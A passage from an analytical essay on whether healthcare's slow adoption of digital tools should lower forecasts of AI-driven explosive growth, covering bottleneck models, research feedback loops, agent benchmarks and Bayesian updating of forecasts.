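In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it describes AI. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, all research adds to one general stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task at once. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because those offer the most profit. In the two-sector model, healthcare ends up with 69 percent of all spending, so a company that found a way to automate nursing could earn more than one that improved anything else.

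Coey's other main objection is that slow-growing human labour limits growth in the model. If AI systems work like additional employees, a firm can add as many as it can afford to run. He also suspects that some of the numbers the model holds fixed, such as how productive research is, will change as AI gets better at research. He admits that proposing extensions to the model is much easier than building them, and he doesn't give a growth forecast.

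The healthcare evidence supports part of Coey's argument, since drug companies have for decades earned large sums from pills that keep people out of hospital. But money can't attract innovators to a task that the law reserves for people. However much Americans spend on mammograms, a company can't sell one unless a doctor reads it. Higher spending would put pressure on Congress to change the law, but it would also give the people who receive the money more reason to resist.

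Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, and expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Growth would then reach at least 30 percent by 2040, limited by energy and similar constraints instead of labour. The claim about elasticity follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes once machines can do every task. The date for the robots is a guess, based largely on extrapolating AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones.

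### Low growth in a rich country

In the earlier essay, Coey separately argues that measured growth can fall to zero while the output of code is still growing explosively, even if Jones and Tonetti are right about growth. Economists usually calculate total growth by weighting each sector's growth by its share of spending. As code becomes abundant, its price collapses and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so its rapid growth adds less to the total.

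In the two-sector model, if workers do not move between sectors, growth fades to almost nothing as output approaches 5.6 times its starting level. People would then be about 5.6 times as rich as Americans are now, a gain that would take almost 90 years at 2 percent a year. Such an economy might be described as stagnant, but it would not resemble today's economy on the edge of a recession.

The choice of statistics matters too. If statisticians valued everything at today's prices instead, output after ten years would be

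0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 8.4

times as high, rather than 3.8. The larger figure exaggerates the benefit, because it counts the tenth gadget as being worth as much as the first. Coey concedes in a footnote that the standard method can track living standards over long periods, on certain assumptions about what people want as they get richer. In the two-sector model those assumptions hold, and 3.8 is the right measure of how much better off people are. In real life statisticians also struggle with new products and better quality. Coey's example is artificial light, whose improvement brought enormous benefits that GDP mostly missed. Medicine has the same problem, since a drug that gives people ten healthy years may add little to GDP.

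Coey also doubts that a slow sector will stay irreplaceable. Baumol's standard example was the string quartet, which needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but recordings have become a good substitute for most listeners. In healthcare, a pill that prevents a heart attack replaces a hospital stay, and a chatbot's answer replaces some visits to the doctor. Better substitutes raise the elasticity of substitution, and when it is above 1, the two-sector model has no ceiling.

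### The last few percent

No chatbot or pill will replace everything that happens in a hospital, so the long-run limit depends on how much work remains for people. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and the other 5 percent always need a person. Among their examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades is helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Output rises by a factor of

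20^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

which is about 3.6 with their elasticity of 0.3 and 20 with an elasticity of 0.5. If only 1 percent of tasks hold out, the limits are 7 and 100.

Healthcare could contribute to that remainder because some tasks may be too hard for machines, such as calming a frightened patient, and because the law may reserve others for people, such as signing a prescription that software could write. The formula gives the same limit in both cases. But where one doctor can sign for thousands of patients, counting every licensed task as a weak link would greatly overstate how much healthcare slows the economy.

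## How far should the healthcare evidence move a forecast of takeoff?

Much faster AI progress, much faster growth in measured output, and much better health are separate forecasts, though arguments about the future of AI often treat them as one. Any of them could come true without the others. AI companies could make very rapid progress for several years while GDP grows at 3 percent, or factories could boom while hospitals carry on as before.

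The record of digital tools in healthcare is good evidence about how soon American care will get cheaper. It is weaker evidence about economic growth, and weaker still about AI progress, because hospitals supply almost nothing that AI companies need to build better models.

### What AI progress runs on

Better algorithms, more computing power for training, or better data can improve an AI model. If AI does some of the research, a better model helps to produce the next one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three such feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or helps produce more chips. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50, 65 and 80 percent, respectively. These are informed guesses. People who expect a takeoff look for its causes in laboratories,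 chip factories and the power stations that supply them. An AI company could train its next model on schedule even if American hospitals still relied on fax machines in 2035.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed economic model of these loops. In the model, better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. Those researchers help design better chips, which run still more AI. Some of the AI also produces ordinary goods and services, and the extra income pays for more research and more chips. But research has diminishing returns, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Growth becomes explosive if the loops are strong enough to overcome this.

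In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of the work, the condition for explosive growth is that a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate and 13 percent is enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods, such as medical care. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and output approaches infinity within six years.

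Suppose that AI never takes over a single task in healthcare, and that healthcare accounts for 18 percent of the tasks outside software research. The other sectors could still bring the average up to 5 percent by automating

0.05 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 6.1%

of their own tasks. In this model, then, a complete failure in healthcare raises the requirement elsewhere by about one percentage point.

The thresholds are so low partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which rules out the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti stress. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

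Economists also disagree about whether automating research is enough for a growth explosion. An earlier presentation by Davidson and colleagues, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), opens with a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He concedes that regulation could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but thinks that automating AI research would set off a feedback loop strong enough to solve the remaining problems. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone. If they are right, forecasters of growth have to consider how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI, even if forecasters of AI progress do not.

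### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study the software loop more closely. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the company hires no more people and buys no more chips. It occurs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

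If the product is 0.6, a 10 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI better at research, which leads to a further improvement of 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, with the total approaching 25 percent. If the product is 1.1, the successive improvements are 10, 11 and 12.1 percent, and they keep growing.

Cunningham and colleagues have estimates for two of the three numbers. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while companies have roughly tripled their research inputs. They measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and on that scale the third number is about 6.5. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more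 than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic staff said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and if AI had made no difference at the start of that period, the gain per point is

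ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't get four times as many results if she still has to wait for chips to run her experiments. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

Their conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process, and substituting it while leaving everything else alone more than halves the gain that AI has to deliver:

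| Assumption | Gain in research productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Needed, if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year | 15% |
| Needed, if algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year | 7% |
| Achieved, if AI has made researchers 4 times as productive | 9% |
| Achieved, if AI has made researchers twice as productive | 4% |

With the values in the second and third rows, the loop is already past the threshold. However, the threshold may need to be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, companies are getting less progress from each unit of research than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and agents.

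A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. AI is likely to be most useful for improving things that are easy to test, such as the code that runs a model on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Once such gains run out, progress would depend on the parts of the research that AI hadn't sped up. Experiments could also limit progress, since about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and similar work rather than final training runs.

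Time matters as well. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that many models neglect how long it takes to go round the loop once. If each generation of AI takes six months to build, six years allow only 12 generations, and however large each improvement is, the total is finite. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

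and a year has room for unlimited generations. Runaway growth of the kind in Davidson and colleagues' simulation therefore requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, which training runs and chip factories make hard. Ord thinks this makes a true singularity somewhat less likely, although progress could still be faster than exponential for a while.

None of the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends on hospitals, or on whether anyone outside the AI companies uses the models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve very quickly at the narrow skills needed for AI research while improving slowly at the broader skills that most of the economy needs. A takeoff could then happen in mathematics, software and parts of chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

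### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, reports new measurements of the company's own use of agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The first two rows sort tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Research task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
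|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% |

The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The figures are estimates, and the tasks may have become harder over that time, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work. If so, the real improvement was larger than the table shows.

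If all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, an agent that completed 46 percent of them would leave her with 54 percent of her work, and she could do about 1.9 times as much, provided she could tell instantly which tasks it had done properly. The gain would be smaller in practice because checking takes time and much of her work is deciding what to try. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's previous report, says that the agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and watched experiments, and that high-level planning was a small part of their work. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also bought a lot more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

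The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher. But OpenAI is willing to pay these bills, in contrast to the hospitals that bought electronic records because of a subsidy.

The obstacles that held back savings in healthcare are mostly missing in AI research. The company that buys the computing power also gets the benefit of faster research. No licensing board decides who may edit training code, and no outside payer has to create a billing code for an agent's work. A programmer can often test that work within minutes. OpenAI's staff can presumably also reorganize their work around AI more easily than a hospital's staff can.

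### If hospitals don't pay for AI

Hospitals could still affect AI progress because AI companies need revenue to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor friction in the use of AI will slow the growth of revenue and therefore of computing power.

A rough calculation suggests that healthcare alone would not slow them much. Suppose healthcare would have supplied 18 percent of an AI company's revenue, in line with its share of GDP, and instead supplies nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the company makes up the shortfall in

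ln(1 ÷ 0.82) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.18 years

or about two months. If half the economy refused to buy, the delay would be under eight months. The delay gets longer as growth slows. At 30 percent a year, losing healthcare would cost the company nine months.

Healthcare also already pays for AI. Hospitals buy AI scribes and medical coding tools because they bring in revenue, and an AI company earns as much from software that raises medical bills as from software that lowers them. The incentives that keep care expensive may therefore help finance AI research.

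Investors are a more serious concern because they, not customers, provide most of the money AI companies spend. If disappointing results in hospitals convinced investors that AI would disappoint everywhere, they might withdraw far more than 18 percent. Spending also can't outgrow the economy for long. If AI companies spent 1 percent of GDP and tripled that share every year, they would be spending 81 percent after four years. Long before then, further growth in spending would have to come from growth in total output, so slow sectors would begin to affect AI progress too. Cunningham and colleagues call this "running out of GDP."

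### Resistance that reaches the laboratories

Political resistance could slow AI research more directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

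Healthcare offers a precedent for what such rules might do. State laws on who can prescribe don't affect AI training. But if Congress required approval for each new AI model, as the FDA does for many medical devices and their major updates, each generation would have to wait for approval before it could help build the next. With a six-month review, a company could produce at most two generations a year, however quickly its AI could design them. The rule would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since those are the ones that do its research. Ord lists enforced pauses and limits on monthly progress among the possible restrictions.

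Medicine also shows that legislators will restrict software that replaces a well-organised profession, as Illinois did with psychotherapy. AI researchers have no licensing board to defend their jobs, so any resistance to automating their work will have to come from people worried about the consequences. It is hard to predict the strength of that resistance from the behaviour of doctors.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

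Tyler Cowen has made the best-known case that slow sectors will keep the takeoff slow. In a Marginal Revolution post and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, both in 2025, he argued that human bottlenecks, such as drug trials, matter more as AI gets better, and that the Baumol effect gives slow sectors a growing share of the economy. He counted government, healthcare, education and nonprofits as roughly half of American output, and expected them to use AI badly for a long time. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Over 40 years, that would make the country about 22 percent richer than it would be otherwise, a large gain but not transformative growth.

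Healthcare is the best evidence for the part of this argument about slow adopters, but it gives less support to Cowen's guess that AI will add half a percentage point to growth. If half the economy gets nothing from AI and total growth rises by half a point, the other half must be growing only about one point faster than before. Cowen's guess therefore requires AI to have a small effect even where firms are free to use it. In the two-sector model, a tenfold gain in the fast half alone produced total growth of about 6 percent a year.

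AI's effect could still be that limited for reasons unrelated to hospitals. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist who studies innovation, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. His examples range from cancer treatments to software design, and the same AI could transform one of those fields much sooner than the other.

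### Organisations that change slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor introduced a broader version of the argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani now call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast AI improves.

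They criticise the many AI executives who assume that superintelligence will remove obstacles such as regulation and habit. They also criticise defenders of existing institutions, who are good at identifying these obstacles but tend to treat them as permanent. In their medical example, a sceptic may correctly say that clinical trials will delay AI-discovered drugs but fail to ask whether trials could be faster.

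Their argument fits the electronic records that saved money only in areas with plenty of IT skill, and the clinical officers in Nairobi who disregarded good advice. It is weaker where new firms can replace old ones. A shop or an accountancy practice that refuses to change may lose its customers to a competitor that uses AI from the start. American patients don't usually choose a hospital by price, so an inefficient hospital can survive for decades. Organisational change will therefore probably be faster in competitive industries than it has been in healthcare.

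Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to automating its own research. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and the tasks most evaluations use, where a computer can check the answer. In their own test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. That is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's figures as a measure of scientific judgement. But an AI company doesn't need its agents to write publishable papers. If the agents find a cheaper way to train a model, the company can use it the same day, and the next models may write better papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

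### Programmers adopted AI quickly

Software development is the obvious counterexample to healthcare. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In a survey published in May 2026 by the evaluation group METR, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Less than a year earlier, METR had found in an experiment that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

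Lines of code are a poor measure of output, for much the same reason that billed RVUs are. An engineer with an agent can produce eight times as much code without producing eight times as much useful software. People's impressions of their own productivity are also unreliable, as the doctors in San Francisco showed. Still, programmers clearly changed how they work within about two years, which is less time than hospitals took to agree on how to exchange records.

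A forecaster can't simply generalize from programmers either. Programmers work on computers all day, can test what AI gives them and rarely need permission to use it. It is hard to decide whether a bank, a school or a building firm is more like healthcare or programming. Much of a bank's work is already digital, but regulators watch it closely. A building firm has more freedom over its methods than a hospital does, but AI can't yet lay bricks. Schools look a lot like hospitals, since both have licensed staff and receive public money.

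Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey covers more than healthcare, and it is stronger evidence than the healthcare record against a forecast of rapid growth soon.

### What the forecasts assume

The published forecasts of growth differ enormously, and part of the reason is that they make different assumptions about adoption. At the low end is Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, summarize his work, he expects only modest gains over ten years because firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. In his calculation, AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within the decade, and doing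 so cuts their cost by about 14.4 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

That is the total rise in productivity over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The 23 percent is the assumption about adoption. If firms automated every exposed task at the same saving, the total would be only 2.9 percent. So Acemoglu's forecast depends even more on his assumptions about what AI can do, which he took from early studies of chatbots and similar tools. Evidence about hospitals does little to confirm or refute those assumptions.

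| Source | Forecast | Assumption about adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity up at most 0.66% over ten years | Firms automate about a quarter of exposed tasks |
| Executives in the survey | Productivity up 1.4% and output up 0.8% over three years | What they expect at their own firms |
| Cowen | Growth about half a point higher each year | Half the economy adopts slowly |
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | Output heads for infinity within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks |

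The last row describes what would happen under certain conditions, and Davidson and colleagues do not predict that those conditions will hold. Only the executives' forecast comes from people who will decide whether to adopt AI, but it covers just three years, and the executives may not have considered AI much better than today's.

Forecasts of AI progress are a separate group, because that progress doesn't depend on adoption outside the AI companies. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.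 He knows more about the technology than most forecasters, but he has a stake in its success.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that such disagreements are largely about history. People who expect a transformation tend to see technological progress as a long acceleration that will continue, while sceptics doubt that this pattern holds or that AI will follow it. On this view, two people can agree on every fact about electronic health records and still draw different conclusions, because one sees a typical example of what happens when society adopts a technology and the other sees a badly designed product in an unusually dysfunctional market.

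### From 20 percent to 17, or to 10

Bayes' rule makes that disagreement explicit. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance of transformative growth by 2040, before considering healthcare. She then has to estimate how likely the healthcare record would be in a world that is heading for such growth (*a*) and in one that is not (*b*). By the record, she means that electronic records didn't noticeably cut costs and that by late 2026 AI had saved doctors some time but raised bills. Her new forecast is

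0.2*a* ÷ (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

If she chooses 0.8 for *a* and 0.95 for *b*, the result is

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.76) ≈ 17%

If she chooses 0.4 and 0.9, it is

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72) = 10%

The first pair suits someone who thinks healthcare would probably look like this in late 2026 even if an economic explosion were coming. Electronic records automated little of the work, and few places yet allow AI to treat patients without a doctor's approval, so nobody has seen what happens when software replaces paid labour on a large scale. More than 13 years also remain until 2040, and the rest of the economy could grow extremely fast even if hospitals did not. She keeps *a* below 1 because powerful AI would have had some chance of producing visible savings by now, and *b* below 1 because hospitals might have saved money in an ordinary economy too.

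To justify the second pair, she would have to believe that healthcare is typical of about half the economy, and that transformative growth by 2040 requires those sectors to start changing early. On that path, clear savings should usually have appeared by 2026, at least in organisations with the right incentives. The best evidence for this pair comes from outside ordinary American billing. Kaiser's scribes saved only about 22 seconds a visit, and Britain's national programme failed even though no insurers were involved. If the main obstacle is that large organisations find it hard to change, schools and government offices will have it too.

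The first pair fits the evidence better, mainly because the record contains few tests of AI that finishes a job without a person. Someone who gives the foreign evidence more weight could reasonably end up between the two results.

The same rule gives quite different answers for other forecasts. Starting each at 20 percent makes them easy to compare:

| Forecast | Chance of the record if the forecast is right | Chance of the record if it is wrong | New forecast |
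|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up sharply | 0.90 | 0.92 | 20% |
| Transformative growth by 2040, with healthcare an unusual sector | 0.80 | 0.95 | 17% |
| Transformative growth by 2040, with healthcare typical of half the economy | 0.40 | 0.90 | 10% |
| American care becomes much cheaper by 2040 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 8% |

The healthcare evidence should hardly change a forecast of AI progress, because hospitals would look much the same whether or not AI companies were about to automate their own research. A forecast of better health is harder to place in the table, because electronic records seem to have improved some care without saving money, and progress on new drugs depends mostly on trials.

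A forecaster who updates on healthcare should also update on software. Suppose she thinks programmers' rapid adoption of AI was 90 percent likely if the world is heading for transformative growth and 60 percent likely otherwise. That would raise her probability of transformative growth from 17 percent to 24, or from 10 percent to 14. If she updated on only one of the two sectors, her forecast would be lower than the evidence warrants with healthcare alone and higher with software alone.

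She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Schools and courts may be slow to adopt AI for the same reasons as hospitals, such as licensing and public funding. If she applied the second pair again for schools, as though they were independent evidence, her forecast would fall from 10 percent to about 5, although she would have learned little new. And if she based her original 20 percent partly on regulation and the Baumol effect, she has already allowed for much of the healthcare record and should change her forecast less than either calculation suggests.
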